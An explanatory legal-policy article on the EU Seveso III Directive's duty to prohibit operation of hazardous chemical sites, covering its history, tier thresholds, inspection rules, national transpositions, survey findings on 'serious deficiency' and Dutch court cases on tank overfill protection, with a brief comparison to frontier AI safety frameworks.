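# Prohibition-of-operation powers under the Seveso III Directive

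## The Seveso regime for hazardous sites

The Seveso III Directive is the European Union's main law on major industrial accidents, meaning large fires, explosions and toxic releases at sites that make, use or store dangerous chemicals in bulk. The current text is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012). Member states must write its rules into their own law, so a refinery in Spain, for example, deals with a Spanish authority applying Spanish law. Most of the Directive is about preventing accidents and preparing for them. Article 19 requires a member state to forbid the use of a site, or the part concerned, if the operator's prevention measures are seriously deficient.

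Under the Directive, an establishment is the whole area under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present above set quantities. It may contain several installations, the technical units in which the operator produces, uses, handles or stores those substances. The operator is the person or company that runs or controls the site. The competent authority is the public body, or group of bodies, that a member state appoints to carry out the Directive. The regime does not cover military sites, radiation hazards, pipelines, offshore oil and gas, landfill or most mining.

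### From the 1976 accident to the 2012 Directive

On 10 July 1976 a chemical reaction ran out of control at the Icmesa plant in Meda, near Milan. The plant was making trichlorophenol, and the heat of the runaway reaction produced TCDD, a highly toxic dioxin. Wind carried the dioxin cloud over the neighbouring town of Seveso. *Risk for animal and human health related to the presence of dioxins* puts the release at up to 30 kilograms. According to *A comparative assessment of major international disasters*, the cloud affected about 37,000 residents, 736 of them in the most contaminated zone, and about 200 children developed chloracne, a skin disease that dioxin causes. n-tv's *Als die Dioxin-Wolke über Seveso zog* (2026) recounts that nobody analysed samples until 14 July, after leaves had dropped from the trees and small animals had died. On the fiftieth anniversary Italy's president, Sergio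 Mattarella, spoke of very serious reticence and concealment, according to il Giornale's *Disastro di Seveso, 50 anni fa la fuoriuscita di diossina* (2026).

The Council of the European Communities adopted the first Seveso Directive, *Council Directive 82/501/EEC* (1982), six years later. It obliged manufacturers to take all the measures necessary to prevent major accidents, and to prove on demand that they had identified their hazards and adopted appropriate safety measures. Those holding larger quantities of listed substances also had to send the authorities a detailed notification. The recitals, which set out the reasons for the directive, also include the concern that differing national rules would distort competition. The directive left inspection to national regulations and had no clause on closing a site.

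Seveso II, the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), based its scope on the quantity of dangerous substances on site. The 1982 rules had applied to listed kinds of installation, and the Council concluded that such a list could let equally hazardous plants escape regulation. An analysis of accidents reported in the Community had traced most of them to managerial or organisational shortcomings, so the Directive regulates how a company manages safety as well as what equipment it installs. The disasters at Bhopal and Mexico City, where homes stood close to hazardous sites, led to rules on land use. The Directive also set a default of one on-site inspection a year for the larger sites, and was the first Seveso directive to oblige member states to prohibit operation where safety measures are seriously deficient.

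The 2012 revision was milder. The old Directive's list of substances depended on a chemical classification system that the EU had since replaced. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council noted that the rate of major accidents had remained stable and that the existing provisions were, overall, fit for purpose. The most important changes for enforcement are in the inspection rules, which gained fixed deadlines. Member states have had to apply Seveso III since 1 June 2015.

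### Two tiers, set by quantity

Annex I of the Directive lists hazard categories and 48 named entries, most with two threshold quantities in tonnes. A site where the dangerous substances present reach the lower threshold is a lower-tier establishment, and one where they reach the upper threshold is an upper-tier establishment, whose operator has more duties.

For chlorine, the two thresholds are 10 and 25 tonnes. A waterworks that never has more than 9 tonnes on site is outside the Directive, provided it holds no other substance that counts towards the thresholds. With 10 tonnes it enters the lower tier, and with 25 the upper. The thresholds apply to the maximum quantity present, or likely to be present, at any one time, so an operator cannot rely on an average to stay below them. National law repeats the table, and the schedule published by Ireland's regulator, the HSA (2015), has the same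 two thresholds.

Splitting the hazard among several substances does not help either. Where no single substance reaches its threshold, the operator divides each quantity *q* by the threshold *Q* for that substance and adds up the results:

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + *q*₃/*Q*₃ + …

If the sum is 1 or more, the site is covered. The operator calculates the sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and once for each tier. For example, a site might hold 6 tonnes of chlorine and 30 tonnes of anhydrous ammonia, both toxic by inhalation. The thresholds for ammonia are 50 and 200 tonnes. The lower-tier sum is 6/10 + 30/50 = 1.2, and the upper-tier sum is 6/25 + 30/200 = 0.39. The site is therefore lower-tier, although neither substance alone reaches its lower-tier threshold.

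The upper-tier quantity for dioxins is one kilogram, expressed as TCDD equivalent, so the release at Seveso may have been thirty times the current threshold. Icmesa had no stock of dioxin to declare, because the runaway reaction produced it. The 2012 definition covers such cases by counting as "present" substances that a process could foreseeably generate during a loss of control.

In 2022 the regime covered 11,059 establishments in the 27 member states, up from 10,836 in the same countries in 2018, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025). About 43% were upper-tier and 57% lower-tier. Germany had 34% of them, followed by France with 11% and Italy with 9%. The most common activities were power generation and supply (15%), fuel storage (11%), and wholesale and retail (9%), so many of the establishments were not chemical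 works in the ordinary sense.

It is hard to tell from the accident figures how much the Directive improves safety. The EU's accident database shows 62 major accidents and 24 near misses for 2019 to 2022, and the European Commission treats the low frequency as evidence that the Directive contributes significantly to safety. That may well be right, but the figures have no comparison group. Reports also tend to reach the database between six months and two years after the event, so the latest years look somewhat safer than they were.

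### What the operator must do and write

The operator's duties start with Article 5. Every operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove this to the competent authority at any time. The Major Accident Hazards Bureau, the European Commission's technical unit for chemical accidents, describes this as "one single performance standard" in *The EU Seveso Directive*. The Directive does not list equipment, such as valves and alarms, that would satisfy the duty once fitted. Any dispute is over whether the measures are enough for the particular site, and the operator bears the burden of proof.

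The rest of the chain consists mostly of documents in which the operator makes that proof.

| Document or system | Sites | Author | Examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Both tiers | Operator | Competent authority |
| Major-accident prevention policy | Both tiers | Operator | Competent authority, on receipt or at inspection |
| Safety management system | Both tiers, with simpler forms open to the lower | Operator | Inspectors |
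| Safety report | Upper tier | Operator | Competent authority, which must send back its conclusions |
| Internal emergency plan | Upper tier | Operator, in consultation with staff | Competent authority, through the safety report and inspections |
| External emergency plan | Upper tier | Public authority that the member state designates | The public concerned may comment |

The notification is a basic declaration that identifies the operator, lists the substances with their quantities and physical form, and describes the activity and the surroundings, including anything nearby that could cause an accident or make one worse. For a new site, the operator must submit it a reasonable time before construction or operation begins. The operator must also inform the authority before making significant changes to quantities or processes, and before closing the site permanently.

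The **major-accident prevention policy** is a written statement of the operator's aims and principles, management's responsibilities, and a commitment to keep improving. The operator must review it at least every five years. Only some national laws require operators to submit it to the authorities, so elsewhere an inspector may be the first official to read it.

The operator also needs a **safety management system** to carry out this policy. Annex III requires the system to assign responsibilities and training, and to give staff a procedure for identifying hazards and assessing their likelihood and severity. The system must also cover safe operation and maintenance, including corrosion and ageing equipment, and planning for modifications and emergencies. Staff must report near misses, particularly those in which a protective measure failed, and senior management must review the whole system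 periodically.

The **safety report** is the central document for upper-tier sites. The operator must demonstrate in it that the major-accident prevention policy and the safety management system are in effect, that it has identified possible accident scenarios and taken the necessary measures against them, and that the plant's design, operation and maintenance are sufficiently safe and reliable. Annex II sets the minimum contents, which include the probability of each scenario or the conditions under which it could occur, maps or equivalent descriptions of the areas it could affect, and a review of past accidents with the same substances and processes. The report must also name the organisations that helped to write it, including any consultancies. The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and whenever the authority requests a review because of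 new facts or new technical knowledge.

The competent authority examines the report and must communicate its conclusions "within a reasonable period". The Directive puts no number of months on that.

The operator writes an internal emergency plan for action on the site and gives the authorities the information they need to write an external one. The authorities must complete the external plan within two years of receiving that information, but they may decide not to write one if they give reasons, typically that no accident could have effects beyond the site. Both plans must be tested at least every three years. The European Commission found that in 2022, 21% of existing external plans had not been tested for more than three years. Member states mostly blamed the pandemic, and some blamed a lack of staff or money.

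### Inspection

All these documents give the operator's account of the site. Inspectors compare that account with the plant itself, and Article 20 expressly requires them to check that the safety report adequately reflects conditions there. They need not wait for a report before visiting, and they examine organisation and management as well as equipment.

By default, authorities must inspect upper-tier establishments at least once a year and lower-tier ones at least every three years. An authority may set other intervals if it bases its programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards, which must consider at least the potential impact on people and the environment and the operator's record of compliance. From 2019 to 2022, an average of 65% of upper-tier sites were inspected at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period, and the European Commission reports that the remainder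 came under appraisal-based programmes. In the lower tier, 86% were inspected at least every three years, up from 65%. Authorities must also carry out non-routine inspections as soon as possible to investigate serious complaints, accidents, near misses and breaches.

After each inspection, the authority has four months to send the operator its conclusions and the actions it considers necessary. It must then make sure that the operator takes those actions within a reasonable period. If the inspectors find an important case of non-compliance, they must inspect again within six months. The text does not specify when the six months start. If they run from the first visit, then after a visit on 1 March the findings are due by 1 July and the second inspection by 1 September. An authority that used its full four months would leave the operator only two months to fix the problems before the inspectors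 return.

### No EU licence to operate

Seveso III does not require an operator to obtain an EU authorisation before starting up, nor does it make the authority's approval of the safety report a condition of running the site. The closest equivalent is Article 10(6), which requires the authority to communicate its conclusions on the safety report before an upper-tier operator begins construction or operation and, where appropriate, to prohibit the start under Article 19. Lower-tier operators do not write safety reports, so this check does not apply to them. Any permit a site needs comes from other law, chiefly national law. Under the Directive, an operator that has met its duties may run the site until an authority stops it.

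That arrangement is relevant to AI policy because frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also write their own safety documents. A developer's frontier AI safety framework states which severe risks it tests for and what it will do when they appear. Like the operators who write safety reports, developers know their systems better than any official does and have a commercial interest in keeping them running. The framework is not tied to a licence to operate, so a government that judged one seriously deficient would have nothing to revoke. It would need a separate power to order a stop, like the one EU law has contained for chemical sites since 1996.

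## The duty to prohibit operation in Article 19

Article 19 of the Directive, headed *Prohibition of use*, requires member states to prohibit the operation of a site if its measures for preventing and mitigating major accidents are seriously deficient. It also allows them to prohibit operation if the operator has missed the deadline for a notification, report or other information that the Directive requires. The operator may appeal in both cases.

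Article 19 binds member states, not operators, so an inspector needs a provision of national law to act on. The article mentions the competent authority only once, as the body whose prohibition order the operator may appeal against.

### The mandatory part

Because Article 19 uses the word "shall", an authority that finds an operator's measures seriously deficient must prohibit operation. It cannot settle for a fine, or for a deadline that lets the plant keep running. But the authority has wide discretion over whether to make that finding, because the Directive does not define "seriously deficient". An authority that is reluctant to close a large employer can call the measures deficient rather than seriously deficient. The duty therefore leaves more discretion than its wording suggests, although it does rule out the worst outcome, in which officials record a serious deficiency and do nothing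 about it.

The authority has to judge the operator's measures, so the duty to prohibit operation can apply even if there has been no accident and nothing is leaking. A tank farm with no accidents in thirty years could still meet the test for prohibition if its overfill alarms had not worked for most of that time. The test covers mitigation as well as prevention, so an operator with sound vessels but no workable emergency plan may also face prohibition. The English text joins prevention and mitigation with "and", which leaves some doubt about whether a failure in one is enough. Germany's statute uses "or", so there a failure in either is enough.

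An order can cover a whole establishment, a single installation or storage facility, or any part of these, in both lower-tier and upper-tier establishments. If a site has a chlorine unloading bay and a separate warehouse, and only the bay is unsafe, the authority can prohibit use of the bay and let the warehouse keep operating. If the fault lies in the safety management system, for example because nobody on the site maintains the alarms, an order against one unit will not correct it. The authority must therefore prohibit something, but it has discretion over how much. The duty also covers "bringing into use", so it applies to plant that has never run, whether a new site or a new unit on an existing one, and presumably to a restart after a long shutdown.

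A further sentence, added in 2012, requires member states to take into account, "inter alia", serious failures to carry out the necessary actions in an inspection report. Such a failure is evidence of serious deficiency, but it is not conclusive, since the operator may have found a better solution than the one listed. The words "inter alia" also leave room for a prohibition after a first visit, when there is no earlier report. The sentence probably helps authorities most when they have to defend an order, because an authority that listed an action, allowed time for it and returned to find nothing done has a written record to rely on.

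### Late documents and the right of appeal

The optional part of Article 19 applies when an operator has not submitted a document within the specified period, even if there is no fault in the plant. For the safety report, Article 10 of *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) set a fixed deadline of 1 June 2016 for existing upper-tier establishments, and it allows two years for sites that come under the Directive later. For a new site, however, the report is due "a reasonable period of time" before construction or operation, and after a revision it is due "without delay". It is much harder to show that an operator has missed one of these vaguer deadlines.

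The option to prohibit operation does not cover inadequate documents submitted on time. A thin safety report submitted on time can lead to a prohibition only if the operator's safety measures are seriously deficient. Read literally, "may" allows a member state not to give its authority this power at all. Germany and Britain have both given their authorities the power and let them decide whether to use it.

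An appeal goes to an appropriate body determined by national law, which need not be a court. Article 19 gives this right only to the operator, not to a neighbour who believes the authority should have closed the plant. During the drafting of the 2012 text, the environment committee of the European Parliament (2011) tried to give the public access to review in all cases under the Directive, specifically mentioning inspections, safety reports and operators' general obligations. According to Parltrack's *Control of major-accident hazards involving dangerous substances*, a record of the bill's passage, the final version covers only requests for information and certain cases in which the authority must consult the public. Local residents who want to enforce the duty to prohibit must therefore look to national law for a procedure.

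### Prohibition before start-up

Under Article 10(6), an authority that has examined a safety report must prohibit the bringing into use of a new upper-tier establishment "where appropriate". The better reading is that this phrase does not give the authority discretion, because the paragraph refers to Article 19, under which the authority must prohibit operation if it finds a serious deficiency.

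The prohibition applies only to use, so an operator whose safety report has been found inadequate could apparently continue construction unless planning or permit law prevents it.

The authority repeats the same examination during the life of the site. The operator must send it every updated part of the report, and each time the authority can prohibit continued use. For upper-tier sites, a prohibition can therefore start with an official's review of the report, without a visit to the plant.

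In the 1996 version, the Council of the European Union let the authority either communicate its conclusions, if necessary after asking for more information, or prohibit operation. The 2012 text joins these steps with "and", so an authority that closes a site must also send the operator the conclusions of its examination. These can help the operator decide whether to repair the plant or appeal.

### How the duty entered EU law

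The 1982 directive of the Council of the European Communities had no closure clause. It required authorities to ascertain, if necessary, that the manufacturer was taking the most appropriate measures. National law determined what happened if the manufacturer was not. Article 17 of the 1982 directive left member states free to adopt stricter protection, so a state could have a closure power but did not need one.

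The 1996 Directive ended that choice. Its Article 17 contained the duty to prohibit operation, the option to prohibit it when required documents are late, and the right of appeal. The wording was almost the same as in today's Article 19, except that it lacked the sentence on inspection findings.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) repeated this clause unchanged. It strengthened the rules on inspections by requiring the authority to send the operator a list of necessary actions within two months after each site visit, and then to ensure that the operator carried them out. But it did not link an operator's failure to carry out these actions to a prohibition.

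Parliament's environment committee wanted any failure to complete an inspection action by the deadline to lead automatically to prohibition. Its amendment replaced "seriously deficient" with "clearly deficient" and treated any such failure as a clear deficiency. The committee argued that seriousness is "a matter of appreciation" and therefore likely to cause controversy.

The committee was right about that, but its remedy was flawed because a deficiency can be clear but minor. If an inspector had asked for a missing signature on a training record, an operator who supplied it a day late would have faced mandatory closure. Authorities would probably have protected themselves and the operators by listing fewer actions or setting longer deadlines.

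Parliament and the Council agreed on a compromise, which Parliament adopted by 593 votes to 12, with 6 abstentions. The compromise kept the phrase "seriously deficient". It required the authority to take into account an operator's failure to carry out actions identified in an inspection, but only where the failure is serious. According to Parltrack, it also allowed four months for sending the operator the inspection findings, instead of the two the European Commission had proposed.

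### Penalties, accidents and improvement orders

A prohibition differs from a penalty because it depends on the present state of the operator's measures, and the authority does not have to show that anyone was to blame. Penalties, such as fines, are for breaches that have already occurred. Article 28 requires each member state to set penalties for breaches of its national rules and to make them effective, proportionate and dissuasive. The authority can impose both a prohibition and a fine. The distinction is not always clear, though. In the memorandum to its 2010 proposal, the European Commission wrote of "prohibitions of use and other penalties", and an operator that loses a month's production may also regard a prohibition as a penalty.

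Article 17 of the 2012 Directive, which is unrelated to Article 17 of the 1996 Directive, sets out what the authority must do after an accident. The authority must secure any urgent and longer-term measures, gather the information for a full analysis, make sure the operator puts things right, and recommend ways to prevent a repetition. The 2012 text added a duty to inform the people likely to be affected. None of these actions amounts to an order to close. An accident does not prove that the operator's measures were seriously deficient. However, an upper-tier operator must review its safety report after an accident, and the authority's examination of the updated report can lead to a prohibition.

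An ordinary improvement order requires the operator to change something while the plant keeps running. Germany's Federal Immission Control Act (*Bundes-Immissionsschutzgesetz*, 1974), the country's main law on industrial emissions, also covers plant safety and shows how such orders differ from a prohibition under Article 19.

- **Section 17** allows the authority to issue orders after it has granted a permit, but not if the effort they demand is out of proportion to the result.
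- **Section 20(1)** applies when an operator disobeys an enforceable order, a permit condition or a specific duty in a regulation. The authority may then stop the plant until the operator complies. It must do so if the breach creates an immediate danger to human health, or an immediate and considerable one to the environment.
- **Section 20(1a)** transposes Article 19. It requires neither an earlier order nor an immediate danger.

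Section 20(1a) also lacks the express proportionality test in section 17. Once its threshold is met, the factors it lists do not include the cost of closure to the operator.

### What national law has to add

Article 19 sets out very little procedure. It does not specify whether the authority must hear the operator first, give reasons or allow time before the order takes effect. It sets no maximum duration and lists no conditions for lifting the order. It also has no rule on whether the plant stays shut during an appeal, or on what should happen to the chemicals in a tank the operator may no longer use. Member states have filled these gaps in different ways, as the German and British provisions show.

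| Point | Germany, section 20(1a) | Britain, regulation 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Measures "eindeutig unzureichend" (clearly inadequate) | Measures "seriously deficient" |
| Scope | Installations that need a permit and serve a business purpose, in whole or in part | Any establishment, installation or storage facility, or any part |
| Form | No special form in the subsection | Notice to the operator, with reasons and a start date |
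| End | Prohibition only as long, and as far, as the measures are inadequate | Authority may withdraw the notice in writing |
| Ignored inspection findings | Authority must consider serious failures | Authority must consider serious failures |
| Late documents | Authority may prohibit | Authority may prohibit |

The German threshold is close to the wording that Parliament's committee proposed unsuccessfully. "Clearly" refers to how obvious a fault is and "seriously" to how grave it is, so the two tests can lead to different results. Section 20(1a) covers only installations that need a permit, while section 25 of the Act deals with prohibition for those that do not. A prohibition under section 20(1a) leaves the permit in place, since revocation has its own rules.

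The most useful German addition is the phrase "solange und soweit" ("as long as and to the extent that"), which limits the prohibition to the duration and extent of the deficiency. Once the operator has repaired one of two faulty units, the authority can no longer keep that unit shut under this provision. Under section 59l(4) of Austria's Waste Management Act, the authority must consult the operator before prohibiting operation and must lift the ban once the grounds for it no longer exist.

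Britain kept its version of the rule after leaving the EU, in *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), known as COMAH. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1999* (1999) already contained both the duty and the option, but did not mention storage facilities separately. The competent authority is a pair of bodies, which in England are the Environment Agency and either the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) or, for nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* presents prohibition as one of the authority's duties, alongside inspecting sites and examining safety reports.

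Regulation 23 is stronger than the German subsection on how an order begins, because the operator learns why the authority has acted and from what date the prohibition applies. It is weaker on how an order ends, because the authority "may" withdraw the notice but is not obliged to, even after the operator has fixed the fault. An operator who thinks the notice should never have been served can appeal under section 24 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, as with the ordinary prohibition notices that British inspectors issue under that Act.

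## When safety measures count as seriously deficient

Authorities have to work out for themselves when an operator's measures are "seriously deficient". The official translations of the Directive make this harder, because several of them set a different test from the English text.

### "Seriously" in English, "clearly" in other languages

The English text of Article 19, *Prohibition of use*, uses "seriously deficient", while the German uses "eindeutig unzureichend" (clearly inadequate), as does Germany's statute. The French text uses "nettement insuffisantes" (clearly insufficient), as does the European Commission's *Rapport de la Commission au Parlement européen et au Conseil* (2025). The Danish text uses "klart utilstrækkelige" (also clearly insufficient), as does the Commission's *Rapport fra Kommissionen til Europa-Parlamentet og Rådet* (2021). The environment committee's failed amendment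 would therefore have brought the English text closer to the other three.

A grave fault, meaning one that adds a lot to the likelihood or scale of a major accident, is not always obvious. For example, a chemical plant may rely on a relief valve to vent a runaway reaction, and competent engineers may disagree about whether the valve is large enough. A valve that is too small would be a grave fault because the vessel would burst, but the fault is hardly clear while the engineers disagree. An authority that follows the English wording might have to close the unit, whereas one that follows the German wording could reasonably wait for better calculations.

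An obvious but minor fault would not require closure even under the German wording. For example, an emergency plan may list the telephone number of a fire station that no longer exists. Anyone can see the mistake, but the German wording requires the measures against major accidents to be clearly inadequate as a whole, and one such mistake does not make them so. The two tests therefore give different results mainly when a fault is serious but experts dispute it.

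The Court of Justice of the European Union treats all language versions of EU law as equally authentic, so a national court cannot rely solely on the version in its own language. Where versions diverge, the Court interprets the provision according to the purpose and general scheme of the rules it belongs to.

The Directive aims to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, which favours the English wording because a hidden weakness can kill as many people as a visible one. The general scheme gives that wording less support. The Commission's French and Danish reports use words for seriousness ("graves" and "af alvorlig karakter") where Article 19 deals with ignored inspection findings, so seriousness is part of the provision in all these languages. But a drafter who uses "clearly" and "seriously" in the same paragraph presumably means two different things.

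The best reading is probably that the shortfall must matter for a major accident and that the authority must be able to demonstrate it. On this reading, clarity is a standard of evidence. Article 5 supports this because it puts the burden of proof on the operator. An operator that cannot show that its relief valve is large enough would have difficulty arguing that the deficiency is unclear. A careful official would still draft an order that satisfies both tests.

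### The 2021 survey

Hungary's disaster-management authority surveyed other countries on how they apply the threshold (Domján, 2021, *Survey on Enforcement*). It asked whether any of them had a good practice, such as a detailed checklist in law, that led to a consistent interpretation of the duty to prohibit. Domján presented the answers on 1 October 2021 to the EU's technical working group on Seveso inspections. The authority wanted transparent criteria that would help a prohibition order survive an appeal, a practical concern since a Hungarian court had annulled one closure for insufficient proof.

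The survey had 20 respondents from 19 countries. Fifteen reported that they had no specific criteria for serious deficiency and decided case by case. Romania had criteria in legislation and Norway had them in a guidance document, while Finland and Slovakia gave other answers. These answers total 19, one fewer than the number of respondents. The survey included Germany, Italy and the Netherlands but not France or Spain, which together have almost a fifth of the EU's Seveso establishments. It is good evidence that written criteria are rare, but it does not show that Romania and Norway are the only countries with them.

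Inspectors who decide case by case can still have guidance. Dutch inspectors, for example, use BRZO+'s *Handhavingstrategie Brzo* (2024), which links sanctions to the severity of a violation. Finland has criteria for the improvements that inspectors demand, but those criteria do not define a serious deficiency. If a company misses the deadline for an improvement, the Finnish authority usually turns first to fines and then to prohibition.

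Slovakia's answer comes closer to a definition. It lists an imminent threat to life, health, the environment or property, and an operator's failure to remedy serious violations or serious deficiencies. The first criterion is narrower than Article 19, which does not require an imminent threat, and the second leaves "serious" undefined.

Respondents also suggested criteria that a common list might contain. Many concern equipment:

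- no overfill protection on primary storage tanks
- ineffective bunds, the walls and floors that contain a spill
- failed tests of pressure equipment
- ageing caused by lack of maintenance
- dangerous equipment in use that the safety report does not consider

Other examples of serious deficiencies concern people and organisation. They include too few trained staff, systematic disregard of process-control procedures, missing emergency plans and repeated major violations. Another suggested example was a site with neither constant human presence nor full remote control.

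Some of the suggestions would not help an inspector much. "Absence of necessary safety measures" restates the question, and so does an unacceptable risk that nobody can reduce to a tolerable level, unless national law sets a numerical limit. A serious accident is also on the list, although a well-run site can have one. Major changes in the surrounding area that violate safety distances may have nothing to do with the operator's conduct. The more useful entries describe something an inspector can check during a visit, such as whether a tank has overfill protection or whether a pressure vessel passed its test.

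### Romania's list and Norway's procedure

Romania adopted its criteria in a ministerial order of 8 July 2021. The presentation *Seveso prohibition of use in Romania* lists fifteen of them: six organisational, seven technical and two about location.

Most of the organisational criteria concern documents. The first applies when an operator fails to submit its notification, prevention policy, safety report, internal emergency plan or other required information on time. Three more apply when documents lack the prescribed structure or minimum content, omit the section on protective and emergency measures, or contain too little about the safety management system. The remaining two apply when the operator has not carried out a risk analysis in line with the authorities' guides, or has no emergency response service, either its own or a contractor's.

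Under the technical criteria, the authority checks that the site has working fire protection, safety systems, and measuring and control equipment. The site must also be able to alert people in the areas at risk. The operator must have carried out the technical measures in its safety report or prevention policy and comply with the conditions on best available techniques in its environmental permit.

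Romania judges fire protection and safety systems by the technical rules in force when the plant was commissioned or modernised, so an old plant does not fail merely because standards have risen. A safety system that is not working does not meet the criterion for closure if the operator shows that the fault is temporary and provides adequate compensating measures. Without that exception, a refinery could meet the criterion whenever it took a fire pump out of service for repair.

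The location criteria cover two situations. In the first, the site remains incompatible with its surroundings because the operator has not carried out extra technical measures that the authorities required. In the second, the operator has changed the site or its substances without the legally required review and notification, and the change leaves inadequate safety distances. Both depend on something the operator did or failed to do, so they fit Article 19 better than the survey respondents' broader suggestion about changes in the surrounding area.

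Romania's list is useful because an operator can check its own site against it and an official can cite a specific entry when defending an order. However, the criteria do not measure how serious each deficiency is, so a safety report with the wrong structure appears on the same list as a plant without working safety systems. Romanian authorities can allow for this because they must consider both the principle of safety and the need to avoid unjustified harm to the operator's business, but doing so still requires judgement.

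The Romanian procedure also covers how a prohibition ends. The operator may carry out repairs while the prohibition is in force, and then submits evidence that it has corrected the deficiencies. The authorities examine the evidence, visiting the site if necessary, and propose ending or continuing the prohibition. The operator can go to court at any stage.

Norway, which is outside the EU but took part in the survey, has a joint procedure for all its Seveso authorities. According to Domján, they use it when one of them identifies "obviously inadequate" measures, a phrase closer to the Danish wording than to the English. The procedure is meant to give the authorities a consistent understanding of the situation, appropriate follow-up and, where necessary, a prohibition that they actually carry out. It lists five kinds of inadequacy:

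- serious system deviations
- extensive organisational or technical changes that the authorities consider to affect safety
- operational deficiencies that the operator has not dealt with by the deadline after an inspection
- serious incidents
- messages of concern that the authorities consider serious

Three of the five criteria depend on the word "serious", so the procedure probably does more to encourage discussion among officials than to define the threshold. That discussion is useful when several authorities supervise the same site. But Norway has not published the procedure, so operators cannot use it to predict a prohibition or to argue that the authorities departed from their own criteria.

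### Whether paper failures are enough

The survey also found disagreement about whether to close a plant over missing documents or poor management when inspectors have found nothing wrong with the equipment.

A Belgian respondent thought it would be very difficult to prohibit operation over procedural deficiencies alone, because there had to be "a real, tangible safety problem, not just a paper problem". The respondent could not imagine prohibiting operation over one specific deficiency and would consider it only for very poor performers with many technical and managerial faults. Belgian authorities had considered prohibition or prosecution only after stricter inspection strategies, such as frequent visits and formal declarations from top managers, had failed. A German respondent would not rely on "soft skill deficiencies", such as lack of competence, because they are hard to demonstrate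 in court. German authorities mostly rely on technical deficiencies, with reports from external experts as support.

These are remarks by individual officials, and the Belgian ones are partly in the first person, so they may not represent national policy. But there are good reasons behind them. It is much harder to prove that a shift supervisor's poor training makes an explosion likely than to measure the thickness of a corroded pipe and calculate when it will fail. Closure is also expensive, and a judge may reasonably object to it if the plant would run exactly the same way after the operator filed the missing pages. Article 19 gives the Belgian view some support, because it makes prohibition only optional when a document is late.

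Romania's criteria for prohibition, by contrast, include late or incomplete documents and a missing risk analysis. One argument for this is that Article 5 requires the operator to prove that its measures are sufficient. An operator without a risk analysis has not begun to do so, and the inspector cannot reliably tell whether the site has the right equipment. The Directive also regulates safety management because poor management had led to so many accidents. An authority that counted only technical faults would have to wait until poor management had damaged the plant before it could prohibit operation.

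The 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot in England began when a storage tank overflowed. In later Dutch litigation, Shell argued that the tank had independent overfill protection and that it had failed. If so, an inspector with a list of required equipment could have marked the protection as present. Whether such a device works depends on people testing and maintaining it, and on someone checking that they have.

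"Paper failure" covers at least two situations. In the first, the operator has done the analysis and installed the safeguards but sends the report six weeks late. The Belgian objection is convincing here, and a fine would usually be enough. In the second, there is no report because nobody has done the analysis. The missing document is then evidence that the operator does not know its own hazards, and on a complicated site that can amount to a serious deficiency even if all the equipment works. Romania is right to include a missing risk analysis, but treating an incomplete prevention policy the same way goes too far unless the authorities use their discretion to screen out minor cases.

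The Belgian respondent called the decision to prohibit operation "more strategy-driven than deficiency-driven". That accurately describes a sensible enforcement policy, but the policy is hard to reconcile with the word "shall" in Article 19. If a single fault is grave enough, the article requires prohibition of at least the part concerned, even if the operator otherwise performs well. It does not make prohibition a last resort after other inspection strategies have failed.

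### Overfill protection in the Dutch courts

Technical deficiencies can also be hard to prove. A Dutch respondent told Domján that courts find it very difficult to determine when a major accident could happen and which measures are necessary. In two Dutch cases about storage tanks, the courts had to decide when a missing safeguard proves that an operator's measures are inadequate. The same question arises under Article 19, although neither court applied the threshold for prohibition because both cases concerned demands that a company install equipment.

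The safeguard was independent overfill protection, a separate instrument that automatically stops the flow into a tank when the liquid reaches its maximum level. The Dutch guideline PGS 29, which government and industry wrote together, prescribes it for many tanks that hold flammable liquids, in addition to a high-level alarm. A company may use another solution if it protects at least as well. The guideline became stricter after Buncefield.

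In November 2016, labour inspectors visited Shell's sites at Pernis and Europoort, near Rotterdam. They concluded that 189 tanks did not meet the guideline, and in July 2018 the State Secretary for Social Affairs and Employment ordered Shell to comply. Shell agreed that some of its tanks could produce an explosive vapour cloud like the one at Buncefield, and was fitting the device to those. It objected to the demand as it applied to 24 other tanks, where it said no such cloud could form, and to empty tanks.

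For the 24 tanks, Shell relied on a system it called proactive operator monitoring. Operators had to stop filling before any alarm sounded, and a second person, usually the shift supervisor, checked the levels twice per shift. The State Secretary replied that people make mistakes and that a system without an automatic stop could not be equivalent. More than 95% of the companies covered by the guideline had taken the required measures or were going to.

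The State Secretary also argued that overfilling a tank was already a major accident, because the danger arose at that moment. At the hearing, his side compared overfilling to a drunk driver setting off in a car. Accepting this argument would have made the case simple, since any tank that could overflow would need the device.

The Rotterdam District Court rejected it on 4 August 2021. Collignon and Vleeskens (2021), who published the judgment with a commentary, explain that the court followed a 2019 ruling involving the storage company Vopak by the Council of State, the highest Dutch administrative court in such matters. The Council of State had held that petrol or diesel flowing from a pipe does not necessarily create a serious danger to people or the environment, and that whether it does depends partly on the measures the operator has taken. The Rotterdam court applied the same reasoning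 to an overflowing tank.

The court also held that the guideline was not the only standard. The legal test was the Dutch version of the general duty in Article 5, and a company could depart from the guideline without breaking that duty. The operator bears the burden of proof, but a demand for specific equipment takes away its choice of measures. The authority must therefore give thorough reasons that address the existing measures and explain why more are necessary. In the court's view, the State Secretary had dismissed Shell's monitoring system without giving such reasons.

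Shell had made it sufficiently plausible for the time being that overfilling the 24 tanks could not cause a major accident. It stored some of the liquids below their flash point, the temperature at which they give off enough vapour to ignite. For others, it had calculated that no flammable cloud would form, and the regional environmental agency had checked the calculations. There were also rules against ignition sources around the tanks. Of the stored products, only methanol carried the relevant warnings for toxicity by inhalation, and its tank could not overflow because it could hold the entire contents of the plant it served.

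Shell won only in part. The court let the effects of the demand stand for the tanks where a Buncefield-type explosion was possible, even though Shell had already promised to fit the device. For the empty tanks and the 24 others, it told the State Secretary to investigate further and decide again. He could still demand the device if he showed that overfilling could lead to a major accident and that the monitoring system was not enough to prevent it.

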